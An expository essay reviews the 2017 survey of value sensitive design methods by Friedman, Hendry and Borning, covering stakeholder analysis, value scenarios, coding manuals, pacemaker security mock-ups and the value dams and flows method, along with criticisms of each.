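# The 2017 Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods by Friedman, Hendry and Borning

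## What the survey is and the ideas its methods rest on

Value sensitive design is an approach to designing technology that accounts for human values systematically throughout the design process. Researchers have developed it since the 1990s, at first in human-computer interaction, the field that studies how people use computers. They have applied it to web browsers, heart implants, city planning software and information systems for societies recovering from mass violence. In doing so they developed methods, most of which were described only in papers about particular projects. In *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods*, Friedman, Hendry and Borning (2017) gathered fourteen of these methods in one place. The 63-page article appeared on November 22, 2017 in the journal *Foundations and Trends in Human-Computer Interaction*.

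Friedman, Hendry and Borning are all from the University of Washington in Seattle. Batya Friedman, a professor in its Information School, pioneered value sensitive design. She and David Hendry, an associate professor in the same school, direct the university's Value Sensitive Design Lab, according to *The Lab*, the lab's page about its members. Alan Borning is an emeritus professor of computer science. According to his University of Washington biography, he worked first on programming languages and later on human-computer interaction, including UrbanSim, a simulation of how urban areas develop over 20 to 30 years.

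Friedman, Hendry and Borning wrote the survey because the literature had grown large but nobody had yet collected the methods. A designer who wanted to know how to proceed had to piece the answer together from papers on browser cookies, robotic dogs and web cameras in a public plaza. In October 2017 the three searched Google Scholar for the phrase "value sensitive design" and found more than 3,500 works, including over 400 from each of the previous two full years. A phrase search also catches works that only mention the approach, so the figure overstates the number of projects.

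### Values, stakeholders and tensions

To explain the basic ideas, Friedman and colleagues reprint a story that Alexei Czeskis and colleagues wrote for a 2010 study of technology for monitoring teenagers. In the story, a fictional app called PhoneTracker lets a parent secretly switch on the microphone of a teenager's phone or read the teenager's text messages on a web page. Paul, who is raising his 14-year-old son Ben alone, is appalled when his coworker Betty boasts of using it. She tells him that parents who don't use such a tool are negligent, and he eventually installs it on Ben's phone. He finds nothing wrong, though he learns a good deal about Ben's best friend, Jon. Then Ben catches him looking, and their relationship never fully recovers.

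The survey defines a value as whatever matters to people in their lives, "with a focus on ethics and morality". This is narrower than the definition in the main earlier account of the approach, the 2006 book chapter *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*. In that chapter, Friedman, Kahn and Borning counted anything that a person or group considers important, including morning tea and a walk in the woods, though they too focused mainly on values with moral weight. They took "moral" to cover fairness, justice, human welfare and virtue. Ben's privacy is clearly a moral value in this sense and his taste in phone colors is not, but a design team still has to decide about many values between these two.

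The two texts also differ on whether values are the same everywhere. In 2006 the authors held that certain values are universal and only their expression varies with culture. Inuit families in an igloo, for example, use conventions to secure some privacy without separate rooms. In their 2017 summary of core ideas, Friedman, Hendry and Borning leave out this claim and ask designers to attend to culture and context instead. Friedman, Hendry and colleagues (2020), in *The future of value sensitive design*, list a pluralistic position on values among four changes proposed in 2012, and write that many of those proposals have since become part of the approach.

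Stakeholders are the people whose values count. Direct stakeholders interact with the technology, while indirect stakeholders rarely or never use it but feel its effects. In the PhoneTracker story, Friedman and colleagues treat parents and teenagers as direct stakeholders, and the teenager's friends and their parents as indirect stakeholders. Jon, one of the friends, has never touched the app, yet Paul now knows things about him that Jon's own parents probably don't. Ben, the teenager, is a borderline case because he carries the phone without knowing what runs on it. Friedman and colleagues recommend working through such cases because doing so often improves the analysis. They also accept that one person can belong to several stakeholder groups.

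Indirect stakeholders get their own category because design teams tend to overlook them. In the 2006 chapter, Friedman and colleagues give the example of computerized medical records. Designers had often built these systems around insurers, hospitals, doctors and nurses, with too little regard for patients' privacy. The survey adds that a team should be able to give its reasons for including or excluding a group.

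A team that considers several values and several groups will find value tensions, which are conflicts between values that constrain the design. They can arise within one person, as when Paul wants both to trust his son and to be sure of him, between people, such as Paul and Ben, or between an individual and a group, as when the other parents at work press Paul to conform. They may also shift as a person or a society changes. Friedman, Hendry and Borning advise against treating a tension as an either/or choice. A team designing a monitoring app could look for a version that reassures parents without exposing what teenagers write to their friends. The authors concede that supporting one value sometimes directly hinders another. For those cases they recommend extensive discussion among the stakeholders, but this gives a team little help when the discussion ends in disagreement.

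### How people and technology shape each other

These concepts rest on a view of technology that Friedman and colleagues call interactional. People shape technology through design and use, and technology in turn shapes their experience and their society. This view differs from technological determinism, which holds that technology drives society, and from social determinism, which holds that social forces settle what technology does. In the interactional view, a design favors some uses without dictating any of them. The 2006 chapter gives the example of a screwdriver, which would work poorly as a pillow but is well suited to turning screws and can also serve as a pry bar or a tool for digging up weeds.

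PhoneTracker fits this pattern. Hidden access to the microphone makes spying easy, so the developers bear some responsibility for what follows, but so does Paul, who could have told Ben about the app. If enough parents come to think like Betty, people will see monitoring as part of good parenting, and developers will build for that expectation. The design problem therefore includes the rules and customs around a product, and a team can work on the policy, license or social norm that governs the software's use as well as on the software itself.

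### Three kinds of investigation

Value sensitive design combines three kinds of investigation, which designers repeat as they learn more. In conceptual investigations, they work out who the stakeholders are, which values are at stake, and what a word like "trust" should mean in the project. In empirical investigations, they study people with any method that social scientists use, from interviews to heart rate measurements. In technical investigations, they either examine how an existing technology supports or hinders a value, or design a new one to support it.

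Czeskis and colleagues began with conceptual work on the phone app, writing roughly twenty scenarios before they did any research with families. For the empirical part, they interviewed teenagers and parents. In a technical investigation, researchers would examine what data such an app exposes and to whom, and whether a different architecture could expose less.

The three kinds of investigation are supposed to correct one another, as they did in a browser project that Friedman and colleagues recount in the 2006 chapter. The researchers first worked out what informed consent requires, drawing partly on the ethics of research on human subjects. They then examined how Netscape Navigator and Internet Explorer had handled cookies, the small files that websites store on a visitor's computer, between 1995 and 1999. By default, both still accepted every cookie without telling the user. The team next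 modified the Mozilla browser to keep people better informed, and evaluated the new version as they built it. This work revealed a problem that they might well have missed by studying the concept alone. People who face constant requests for consent may start answering by rote, so the team added to its definition a requirement that asking must not distract users unduly.

No project can run this cycle until every value is secure, so the survey's motto is "progress, not perfection". Friedman, Hendry and Borning compare human values to reliability. Nobody expects software to be perfectly reliable, they argue, yet engineers can still judge a system poor, and its designer negligent, for being unreliable. They want human values to have the same standing. The motto makes the approach usable for a team with little time, but it sets no minimum, so a team could do very little and still call it progress.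 *About VSD*, the Value Sensitive Design Lab's current statement of the approach, keeps the commitment.

### Which methods the authors chose

Friedman and colleagues used four criteria to pick the fourteen methods:

- Researchers had invented the method for investigating values in technology, or had substantially adapted it for that purpose.
- The method is relatively self-contained.
- The methods together cover a broad range of values and application areas.
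- Preferably, several projects have used and refined the method.

The first criterion excludes the most methods. Value sensitive design projects also use ordinary methods from the social sciences and design, and the survey omits those they adopted with little change, such as standard questionnaires and usability tests. Friedman, Hendry and Borning also mention methods that other researchers were developing for cross-cultural design, health informatics, care robots and crowd-work, but leave the analysis of that wider literature to other scholars. None of the criteria concerns whether a method leads to better designs than an alternative would.

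| Method | Purpose |
|---|---|
| 1. Direct and indirect stakeholder analysis | Identify stakeholders and justify their inclusion |
| 2. Value source analysis | Identify where the values in a project come from |
| 3. Co-evolution of technology and social structure | Widen the range of possible designs |
| 4. Value scenario | Represent and elicit values |
| 5. Value sketch | Represent and elicit values |
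| 6. Value-oriented semi-structured interview | Elicit values |
| 7. Scalable information dimensions | Elicit values |
| 8. Value-oriented coding manual | Analyze values |
| 9. Value-oriented mock-up, prototype or field deployment | Represent and elicit values |
| 10. Ethnographically informed inquiry regarding values and technology | Provide a framework for analyzing values, technology and social structure |
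| 11. Model for informed consent online | Supply design principles and analyze values |
| 12. Value dams and flows | Analyze values |
| 13. Value sensitive action-reflection model | Represent and elicit values |
| 14. Envisioning Cards | Serve as a general toolkit for industry, research and teaching |

Six of the fourteen methods are meant to elicit values, which here means drawing out what people value by asking them, showing them something or having them make something. Only one method, value dams and flows, is expressly meant to narrow a list of design options when stakeholders disagree. Friedman, Hendry and Borning evidently saw this imbalance, since they list resolving value tensions among the areas that most need new methods, along with ranking indirect stakeholders.

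Friedman, Hendry and Borning see few fixed constraints on when a team may use a given method, so the numbering is not a sequence of steps. They also expect teams to combine several methods. They illustrate this flexibility with value scenarios. Researchers wrote the scenarios in the phone-monitoring study, homeless young people wrote them in a study of safety, and a third team reused scenarios as prompts in design sessions.

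### What the survey put in order

Friedman had already presented a list of fourteen methods in an award talk in May 2012, but readers could not yet find published descriptions of all of them. Some names were also unsettled. "Scalable information dimensions", for instance, was then called "granular assessments of magnitude, scale, and proximity". The survey gave each method a fixed name, a stated purpose, a short description and a set of key citations in a suggested reading order. It also listed the founding studies with a line or two on what each had done. Researchers had, for example, issued a 36-page coding manual for sorting interview answers about privacy in a plaza and a 61-page one for online conversations among owners of robotic dogs, both as technical reports. After 2017 a newcomer could look up what such a manual contains and which example to read first.

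Much less of the practical advice was new. Friedman, Hendry and Borning acknowledge that their chapter on skillful practice draws substantially on the 2006 chapter, and the two are similar. Both recommend starting from whichever aspect of the project matters most, listing benefits and harms for each group, matching these with values and looking for conflicts. The interviewing tips are nearly the same and include the same example of an older person who does not want the family to know who is visiting. The main addition in 2017 is a step in which designers state the project's values and their own background. The survey omits a passage on fitting value work into an organization whose economic goals may conflict with it. It also refers readers to a table of values often at stake in system design, but the table is missing from the survey. The table is in the 2006 chapter and lists thirteen values,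 including human welfare, privacy, calmness and environmental sustainability.

### Limits of the collection

The survey catalogues methods but does not test any of them against an alternative. Such a test would be hard to run, because Friedman, Hendry and Borning regard using a method as a skilled performance learned through practice, so an expert and a novice may get different results from the same instructions. *Eight grand challenges for value sensitive design from the 2016 Lorentz workshop* (Friedman, Harbers and colleagues, 2021) raises the same difficulty when it asks whether a failed project should count against the method or against the designer who used it. It still lists evaluation among the field's open problems.

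Friedman, Hendry and Borning call their collection "representative" but not complete. It represents their own circle much better than the field. The summary table of the fourteen methods cites 27 different works, and 24 of them have at least one of the three as a co-author. The other three works are by Nathan Freier (2008), by Lisa Nathan (2012), and by Maurits Kaptein, Dean Eckles and Janet Davis (2011). Freier, Nathan and Davis are among the former students thanked in the survey's acknowledgements. This isn't evidence against the methods, since inventors are usually the first to use what they invent, but the citations don't show whether a team with no link to the lab would get useful results from the published descriptions. Some methods have little record of use even within the circle. Value source analysis, the ethnographic inquiry and the action-reflection model each have a single key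 citation, despite the survey's stated preference for methods that several projects had refined.

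## Finding out who is affected and what they value

Friedman and colleagues advise a team to start from one aspect of a project, which can be a value, a technology, a policy or a context of use. In *Improving the Safety of Homeless Young People with Mobile Phones*, Woelfer, Iverson and colleagues (2011) started from homeless young people in Seattle and one value, safety, and then asked how phones could make them safer. Tamara Denning, Tadayoshi Kohno and colleagues started from heart implants and the daily lives of patients who have them, and soon came to questions about values.

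### Listing the stakeholders

The team then lists everyone the technology might affect, usually drafting the list at a desk and correcting it later by talking to people. *Methods*, a University of Washington teaching text, uses electronic health records as an example. If patients can't open their own records, the direct stakeholders are doctors, nurses, insurers, medical researchers and government regulators. Patients are indirect stakeholders, even though an error in the record could lead to the wrong treatment. If the design lets them log in, they become direct stakeholders. Because the list depends on design choices the team hasn't made yet, the team has to revise it as those choices are made.

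Indirect stakeholders are harder to find. *Methods* suggests looking for bystanders, who happen to encounter the technology, and for data subjects, such as drivers whose license plates a police camera records. Animals can also be indirect stakeholders, such as killer whales that suffer from boat noise. Kari Watkins and colleagues analyzed the stakeholders of a phone app for bus passengers and identified bus drivers as important indirect stakeholders.

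*Problems that Matter*, a 2025 lecture for software design students by Gordon, Jackson and Satyanarayan, uses the navigation app Waze as an example. Waze sent drivers down quiet residential streets to avoid traffic. One resident of Takoma Park, Maryland, counted a vehicle every two seconds on a street with a single free lane between parked cars. Waze's co-founder Uri Levine defended the app by arguing that roads are public and everyone has a right to use them. If the company had listed the residents as stakeholders, it could have had this argument before the app sent drivers down their streets, though the list would not have settled it.

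A group on the list may still have no real say. Assembly line workers, for instance, have little control over the systems they work with and may fear the consequences of complaining. Friedman and colleagues ask teams to make it as safe as possible for such people to take part. For people who lack the technical, cognitive or physical ability to take part, they recommend representatives from the same group or, failing that, advocates.

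### Ranking the indirect stakeholders

Few teams can consult everyone on a long list. The survey's rule is to name as many indirect stakeholder groups as possible, then give priority to groups that the technology affects strongly, particularly if a moral issue is involved, and to large groups that it affects somewhat. Residents beside a Waze shortcut would qualify as strongly affected. But the rule gives no way to weigh a few people with a serious complaint against many with a mild one, and the team decides what counts as a moral issue.

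Ajmani, Houtti and colleagues (2026), in *Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work*, object that this leaves the ranking to the researcher's discretion, and so to intuition. They imagine software that judges use in sentencing to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The owner of a for-profit prison has a stake in it, because overestimating the risk would fill more cells and bring in more money. The definition therefore implies that designers should value the owner's perspective. Ajmani and colleagues expect most people to balk at this, but they find nothing in the definition that justifies leaving the owner out.

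In the other, opposite case, the people of Earth legitimately elect a lawmaker who lives on a planet light-years away and is indifferent to what happens here. The definition excludes this lawmaker, who will never use the software or feel its effects, although many people would think an elected legislator should have a say.

Ajmani and colleagues try two fixes. The first, from management theory, counts only those to whom the system has a moral or contractual obligation, which excludes the prison owner. The second draws on critical race theory and gives priority to marginalized people, such as a defendant from a racial minority who has a previous conviction. Both still require judgment. Deciding to whom a system has an obligation is close to the question the team started with. The argument for including the distant lawmaker again is also incomplete, because winning an election does not by itself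 show that the software has an obligation to the winner.

The objection damages the definition more than the survey's full advice. Because the survey also asks teams to justify whom they include and omit, a team could write that the prison owner's interest is financial, while its own concern is with moral values. It could also interview the owner to learn who would profit from inflated scores, without giving the owner's wishes any weight. Outsiders could challenge a choice whose reasons are written down, but they would still need a standard for telling good reasons from bad ones. Friedman and colleagues concede this when they call for new ways to rank indirect stakeholders and single out how to justify "the difficult decision to set some aside".

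### Separating the sources of values

Value source analysis separates designers' own values from everyone else's. The team lists separately the values the project is explicitly committed to supporting, the designers' personal and professional values, and the stakeholders' values. Project values often come from a public process or the terms of the funding, and the team can later judge the finished system against them.

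Friedman and colleagues take their example from UrbanSim, an urban development simulation that Borning worked on. Its designers leaned toward protecting the environment, but one of the project's explicit values was representativeness, which meant treating the environment and other concerns, such as economic development, even-handedly. Stakeholders often disagreed strongly about these matters, so the team scheduled regular design reviews to check that the simulation served the project's values and not just the designers' own. The survey doesn't report whether the reviews changed anything. An obvious weakness of the method is that designers can only list the values they know they hold.

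In 2012, Borning and another researcher, Michael Muller, proposed four changes to value sensitive design. They argued that it claimed too much, which discouraged others from adopting it. They wanted it to take a less universal view of values and to put its lists of values in context. They also wanted published studies to let readers hear more from the participants and to make the researchers' own viewpoint clearer.

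The survey addresses the point about researchers in its step on designers' own background. Its model is a statement from a project in Rwanda. The team explained that the work began at universities in the United States and Canada, that Rwandan counselors and interpreters had joined, and that the project was independent of the Rwandan government and the United Nations. Woelfer and colleagues similarly report that they had volunteered at a local technology center, which helped them gain the young people's trust, and that they greeted participants discreetly on the street so passersby wouldn't notice the connection. Such statements help readers judge the findings, but the researchers remain in charge of the design.

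Friedman and colleagues think a list of common values helps newcomers get started and helps justify value work in organizations that aren't used to it. They also warn that any list is incomplete and can make its entries look more important than the values it omits. A team can also identify values by matching them to each group's benefits and harms. This is easy for an invasion of privacy but harder for a robot's companionship, which involves psychological welfare and perhaps also accountability and identity. The team then draws on the philosophical literature to write a working definition of each key value, a few sentences long. Because a team can do all this without talking to any stakeholders, the survey pairs it with the elicitation methods.

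### Cards, interviews and fieldwork

The Envisioning Cards need the least preparation. Each of the 32 cards has a title and a picture on one side and a theme and a short design activity on the other. The cards cover stakeholders, time, values and pervasiveness (what happens when a technology spreads widely). Titles include "Changing Hands", "Obsolescence" and "Political Realities". The Value Sensitive Design Lab now offers the set as a printable download. The cards suit a team that has an afternoon and no access to participants, but if only designers use them, the results are guesses about other people. Professionals at one workshop used the cards to anticipate the benefits and harms of persuasion profiling, which tailors persuasive messages to the individual.

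Interviews are the better choice when a team needs to know people's reasons. In a value-oriented interview, the researcher describes a feature, asks whether it is "all right or not all right", and then asks why. The reason shows which value is behind the person's judgment. To explore a value tension, the interviewer can describe two people who favor different solutions and ask which one the participant agrees with more. Friedman and colleagues advise against relying on direct questions such as "What is privacy?", because people use many concepts that they can't readily explain. Questions about a hypothetical case, an everyday event or a task the person has just done work better. To write such questions, the team must first decide what the value involves, and a poor definition will affect every question. The interviewer should therefore follow up on topics that participants raise themselves.

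A 2006 study by Friedman and others of webcams in a public plaza shows why it matters to ask people what they value. The cameras sent live images to large displays in university offices. The people watching were direct stakeholders, and the people crossing the plaza were indirect stakeholders. People gave reasons besides privacy for their views. One participant thought the university could have a right to film because it owned the plaza, while another felt a kind of property right in their own image. Both claims concern property, but they support different designs. Friedman and colleagues conclude that such displays may intrude on the privacy and security of passersby, especially women. A separate study by Peter Kahn and others found that the displays may have physiological benefits for people in windowless offices. A team that had interviewed only the office workers could easily have missed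 the possible intrusion on passersby. Researchers later repeated the interviews in Sweden for comparison.

The webcam study also used scalable information dimensions, a method in which the researcher repeats a question while changing one quantity. The researchers examined how people's views depended on how widespread the cameras were and how near. Sean Munson and colleagues applied the method to online public records of house sales and political donations. They asked people how comfortable they would be with searches by state, then by city, zip code, neighborhood, home address, last name and full name. The method suits cases where people accept something up to a point and the designer needs to find that point. But a steadily rising scale may itself suggest to people that they ought to object at some point.

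Some conflicts appear only after people have lived with a technology for a while. Ethnographic inquiry, in which a researcher spends a long time with a community, is meant to find these. Lisa Nathan studied two ecovillages, one well established and one just forming. At the new one, email sometimes conflicted with the members' commitment to equal access to information, because some had little money, technical skill or internet access. A single interview before the village adopted email would probably not have revealed this. The method takes too long for many commercial projects.

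### Value scenarios in three studies

A value scenario is a short story about a technology in use that brings out its long-term, widespread and indirect effects. The writer gives a character a goal, adds obstacles and follows the consequences for that character and other people. The teaching text *Methods* suggests 50 to 200 words for a short scenario. Scenarios are most useful early, when there is nothing to test yet. Much depends on who writes them, as three linked approaches show.

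Czeskis, Dermendjieva and colleagues (2010), in *Parenting from the Pocket*, wrote their own stories, some less bleak than that of Paul and PhoneTracker. In one, a man seems to follow 15-year-old Naomi off a bus. She and her parents then choose an app that lets her send messages and photographs to a server, which releases them only under a court warrant. Naomi likes the app because she decides when to use it. Writing both favorable and unfavorable stories kept the researchers from treating all safety technology as spying.

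They then interviewed 18 people, nine teenagers and their parents. Participants first imagined that their own family used a monitoring app, and then that the family of the teenager's friend did. Their responses differed significantly between information about a teenager's inner state, such as mood, and information about surroundings, such as location. Responses also differed between emergencies and ordinary situations, and according to whether people received a notification. From the stories and interviews, the researchers derived the technical requirement that a system should strongly protect a teenager's information in ordinary life but release it immediately in an emergency. Nine families can reveal this distinction, but the sample is far too small to show how many families would draw it in the same place.

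Scenarios that researchers write contain only what the researchers thought of, so Woelfer and colleagues asked 43 participants to write them instead. The participants were 19 homeless young people aged 19 to 32, four service providers, two university police officers and 18 community members. Each wrote a story, real or fictional, about how a cell phone could help keep a homeless young person safe. In about half the stories, something goes wrong and the main character calls for help.

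The less typical stories were more useful for design. One young woman wrote that holding a phone to her ear while hitchhiking makes a "weirdo" less likely to stop. This could work even with a broken phone. A young man wrote that calling the police about a crime could get you beaten up for "snitching", and another wrote that an expensive phone might make a confrontation worse. The researchers concluded that a phone should let people call for help without anyone noticing, for example with a panic button that works by touch. The instructions asked how a phone could help, so the few stories in which it did harm deserve more attention than their number suggests.

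Being allowed to make up stories also protected the writers. One young man told a fairy tale in which three little pigs use a phone to warn one another about a big bad wolf. The researchers read it as a story about the police. "Letting people know where I feel safe, makes me feel less safe," a participant said in the group discussion.

Before writing, participants had made value sketches, a method for capturing knowledge that people find easier to draw than to describe. They marked safe places in green and unsafe ones in red on a map of the neighborhood, once for daytime and once for night. The researchers analyzed 50 maps. They left out the community members' maps, which did not address safety for homeless young people. This suggests that a team using this method should make clear whose safety it means. The young people marked service agencies as safe in 28 of 32 cases and bars as unsafe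 in all eight. They also marked more places as unsafe at night (42%) than by day (29%), but the difference was not statistically significant.

The maps alone would have given too positive a picture of the agencies. All the young women marked the agencies as safe, but in discussion they complained about what particular staff members had done. One of the agencies had also recruited the young people for the study, which may have encouraged favorable answers.

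Woelfer and colleagues deliberately left "safety" undefined, although the survey recommends working definitions. Their choice helped in this case, because a definition based on protection from crime might have treated the police only as a source of safety. The young people described the police as a threat, but also as people they would call in some emergencies.

Researchers then used the stories in co-design, in which stakeholders make and revise design proposals themselves. In *A value sensitive action-reflection model*, Yoo, Huldtgren and colleagues (2013) asked homeless young people, service providers and police officers to model, in paper and clay, a phone that might keep a homeless young person safe. Once the participants had a first design, the researchers gave them 11 of the stories. Participants picked one, considered how well their phone would work in that situation, and wrote down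 what they would change or why no change was needed. The researchers used Envisioning Cards as prompts in the same way.

This cycle of making, reflecting and revising is the value sensitive action-reflection model. It suits people who have never designed anything, because they can respond to a concrete situation instead of discussing values in the abstract. Participants must also justify leaving a design unchanged, which makes the prompt harder to ignore. But whoever selects the prompts has much influence over which problems participants notice. The survey's account of the study also omits how many designs changed in response to the prompts.

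*Value Sensitive Action Reflection Model*, a short online guide for practitioners, reduces the procedure to a session for four or more people. They make a sketch or prototype, revise it once from a stakeholder's perspective and once from a user's, and then present it. This is quicker, but participants have to imagine the other person's perspective instead of reading that person's story. A police officer imagining life on the street, for example, might not think of the danger of being called a snitch.

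## Turning what people value into design decisions

After the interviews, stories and sketches, a team has many statements in people's own words. It must sort these statements, find out how people judge particular designs, and choose among them.

### Sorting the answers

A value-oriented coding manual is a written set of categories for sorting interview answers, stories or drawings. Each category has a label, a definition and, as a rule of thumb, up to three sample responses. Researchers build the categories partly from the answers and partly from their analysis of the subject. In the manual for the plaza webcam study, which Friedman and colleagues use as an example, "privacy" covers any appeal to a person's claim or right to decide what information about them reaches others, and "property" covers appeals to ownership.

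| Category | What the speaker appeals to | Sample response |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy: private content | Some things are personal | "because it's your personal thoughts and feelings" |
| Privacy: legitimate use | Viewers need a good reason | "there's absolutely no reason for anybody to need to know" |
| Privacy: anonymity | Viewers should not be able to identify people | "it's perfectly fine if we're not capturing people, individual people" |
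| Privacy: control | People can guard information themselves | "it depends on how closely you guard it" |
| Property: tangible | Ownership of a place or thing | "it's university property" |
| Property: intangible | Ownership of something like one's own image | "I feel a different property right" |

The team would have to sort the privacy objections by reason, rather than file them all under "privacy", to know what to change. It could blur faces if most objections concerned anonymity, or limit who may watch if most concerned legitimate use.

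The manual also has a "technology" category for answers such as the remark that anybody could film in the plaza anyway. A careless coder might count that remark as approval, though it only describes what is possible. Teams can check a manual by having a second person sort the same answers with it and measuring how often the two agree.

### Letting people judge rough designs

People find it hard to judge a technology that doesn't exist yet, so a team asks them to react to a rough mock-up, a working prototype or, in a field deployment, the technology itself in everyday use. Designers of all kinds use these techniques, and value sensitive designers adapt them to bring out value tensions and effects on indirect stakeholders.

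In *Patients, Pacemakers, and Implantable Defibrillators* (2010), Denning, Borning and colleagues used mock-ups to study a conflict between security and safety. In 2008, researchers including some of the same team had shown that an attacker with cheap homemade equipment could wirelessly read private data from one implanted defibrillator, change its settings or make it deliver a large shock. A password would keep attackers out, but it could also keep out emergency staff, who must switch off a defibrillator before operating so it doesn't accidentally shock the patient.

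The team interviewed patients at a Boston clinic and reported on 13 of them, nine with pacemakers and four with defibrillators. They were 41 to 80 years old. Each patient saw mock-ups of eight security systems, which were grouped by type and shown with the groups in random order. For example, a translucent sticker with a barcode represented a tattoo. The patients then said which systems they liked, disliked and would choose. The researchers could not code two patients' answers, so the results cover 11.

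| Mock-up | How the system would work | Liked | Disliked | Would choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical alert bracelet | Password engraved on the back | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Visible tattoo | Password as a barcode on the skin | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Ultraviolet tattoo | Same barcode, visible only under black light | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Plain wristband | Blocks strangers while worn; taking it off opens access | 0 | 4 | 0 |
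| Emergency wristband | Also warns of strong magnets and calls 911 in a cardiac emergency | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Customized wristband | Also has a function the patient picks, such as a watch | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Emergency-sensing implant | Opens access when it detects an emergency | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Contact device | Staff hold it against the patient's body to gain access | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Security specialists at conferences had repeatedly suggested tattoos to the researchers, since patients can't lose them. The researchers suspected that patients would object, and six of the 11 disliked the visible tattoo. A Jewish patient associated it with concentration camps, and another patient associated tattoos with drunks. Patients liked the emergency wristband significantly more than the other two, which suggests that they would put up with a wristband if it made them safer. They complained, for example, that they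 would have to charge wristbands and that wearing one would show strangers they were ill.

The mock-ups were deliberately rough to suggest that the designs could still change, but some patients reacted to how the object looked instead of the idea behind it. To reduce this problem, Denning and colleagues used two different-looking sets of props for the wristbands. A second coder independently sorted the patients' evaluations. Agreement between the coders was good, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.754, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

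Some questions require a mock-up that responds to people. In *Value Sensitive Design*, Friedman and Hendry (2019) describe Nathan Freier's study, in which children played tic-tac-toe with an on-screen character that a hidden person controlled. Of the 8- and 9-year-olds, 90% attributed moral standing to the character when it claimed to have rights, compared with 47% when it didn't. A drawing of the character probably wouldn't have revealed this difference.

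### Value dams and flows

When stakeholders disagree about the options, a team can use value dams and flows. Jessica Miller and colleagues introduced the method in 2007, according to the University of Washington's *Integrating Technical with Other Investigations*, a course handout. They were designing CodeCOOP, a system for sharing knowledge and program code within a large software company. The method has four steps:

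1. List the options, which can be technical features or rules for using the system.
2. Ask stakeholders about each option, including whether they strongly object to it.
3. Remove any option that even a small percentage strongly object to. These are the dams.
4. Among the options that remain, favor those that many people like. These are the flows.

Friedman and colleagues report that projects have removed an option when about 7 to 10% of stakeholders strongly objected to it. They call the right threshold an open research question. For flows, they ask only that "a good percentage" of people find the option appealing.

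In step 2, Friedman and Hendry recommend asking how a specific feature affects a specific value. A participant might rate from 1 to 5 how much they agree that they would trust an anonymous reply less. Friedman and Hendry found it less useful to ask people to balance two values in the abstract, for example by setting a slider between reputation and trust. The CodeCOOP team asked about specific features and values, and used the answers first to discard features and then to rank the rest.

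Asking about values early seems to have helped CodeCOOP. In Friedman and Hendry's book, Janet Davis compares it with BlueReach, another system for sharing knowledge at work. BlueReach's designers treated reputation mainly as an incentive, since people who share useful information look good. Researchers found only after a disappointing launch that fear of damaging their reputation kept people from using it. Before building CodeCOOP, Miller's team had considered that an employee might be embarrassed to ask a silly question, and CodeCOOP's launch succeeded. But the comparison covers only two systems, which may have differed in many other ways.

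For example, suppose a team asks 100 people about four options and removes an option if the share of respondents who strongly oppose it reaches the threshold.

| Option | Like it | Strongly oppose it | Result at a 10% threshold | Result at a 7% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 12 | Out | Out |
| B | 55 | 3 | In | In, most liked |
| C | 30 | 2 | In | In |
| D | 60 | 7 | In, most liked | Out |

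If people voted for every option they liked, A would win. With dams and flows, A is out at a threshold of either 10% or 7% because 12 people strongly oppose it. D wins at 10% and B at 7%, and both thresholds are within the range that projects have used. A team that sets the threshold after seeing the answers can therefore pick the winner, so it should set the threshold first.

Even then, chance may decide the result. If the 100 people are a random sample and seven of them strongly oppose D, the share in the whole population could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 14%. Chance matters more in smaller samples. Among 13 people, one objector is 7.7%, enough to remove an option at a 7% threshold. A lack of objectors doesn't prove much either. If 9.5% of a population strongly oppose an option, about one in 20 random samples of 30 people will contain no objectors. To rule out 7% opposition with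 95% confidence, a team would need to sample 42 people and find no objectors.

A small group's opposition can also be hard to see in the overall percentage. Suppose five of the 100 people are bus drivers and the other 95 are passengers. If all five drivers strongly oppose an option and no passenger does, opposition is only 5% and the team keeps the option. The team could calculate percentages for each stakeholder group separately, but it would then need enough people from every group.

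The heart patients' answers show how strict the method can be. One patient in 11 is 9%, so a 7% threshold would remove every system except the contact device, which only three patients liked. However, Denning and colleagues asked what patients disliked, and patients can dislike a system without strongly objecting to it. None of the 11 disliked the contact device, but with such a small sample, nearly a quarter of all such patients could still dislike it.

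The researchers therefore adapted the method to choose a set of systems instead of a single one. They started with the contact device because nobody disliked it, then looked for systems that appealed to other patients. The emergency-sensing implant was a poor addition because it mostly appealed to the same people. Adding the emergency wristband gave seven of the 11 patients a system they liked, and adding the ultraviolet tattoo raised that to nine. The other two patients liked none of the eight systems.

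Offering patients a choice of systems would also create problems. In an emergency, staff would lose time working out which system a patient had. Hospitals would need equipment and training for all three, and manufacturers would have to pay for more regulatory approvals. Denning and colleagues list these problems but don't weigh them against the patients' preferences. For an unconscious patient, a short delay could matter more than having been able to choose the system.

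### Preferences and moral values

Counting objections gives equal weight to the patient who thinks of concentration camps and the patient who finds a wristband ugly. Noëmi Manders-Huits made a broader version of this criticism in 2011, which *Design Patterns for the Common Good* (Conwill, Levis and colleagues, 2025) summarizes. Designers who ask stakeholders what they value learn what people want, but not what people should want according to some ethical theory, so the designers can't separate "genuine moral values from mere preferences, wishes and whims". Manders-Huits argued that designers should use value sensitive design together with an explicit ethical theory.

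People may also fail to object to something that could harm them. Ten of the 12 heart patients who gave a usable answer were not concerned that someone might change their device's settings without permission, even though an attacker could trigger a shock. A team guided only by these patients' worries might have dropped security. But when the researchers asked about future devices, seven of nine patients agreed that something should be done to protect them.

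Defenders of value sensitive design can reply that asking stakeholders is only part of the approach. In the 2006 chapter, Friedman and colleagues warn that "is" does not imply "ought". They use conceptual investigations to consider whether moral values, such as a right to privacy, should outweigh non-moral values, such as aesthetic preferences. The survey refers designers to the philosophical literature for working definitions. A team can also commit to explicit project values, as the UrbanSim team did, and reject a popular option that violates them. It could use a coding manual to separate objections about dignity from those about appearance before applying any value dam.

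This reply answers the charge that designers can't tell a moral reason from a whim. But designers still don't know which moral theory to use, or how much more a moral reason should count. The 2006 chapter raises but doesn't settle the question of whether moral values should override preferences. Project values may come from a funder, who can be wrong. When both sides have moral reasons, as when a parent's duty to protect conflicts with a teenager's privacy, separating moral reasons from whims doesn't settle the disagreement.

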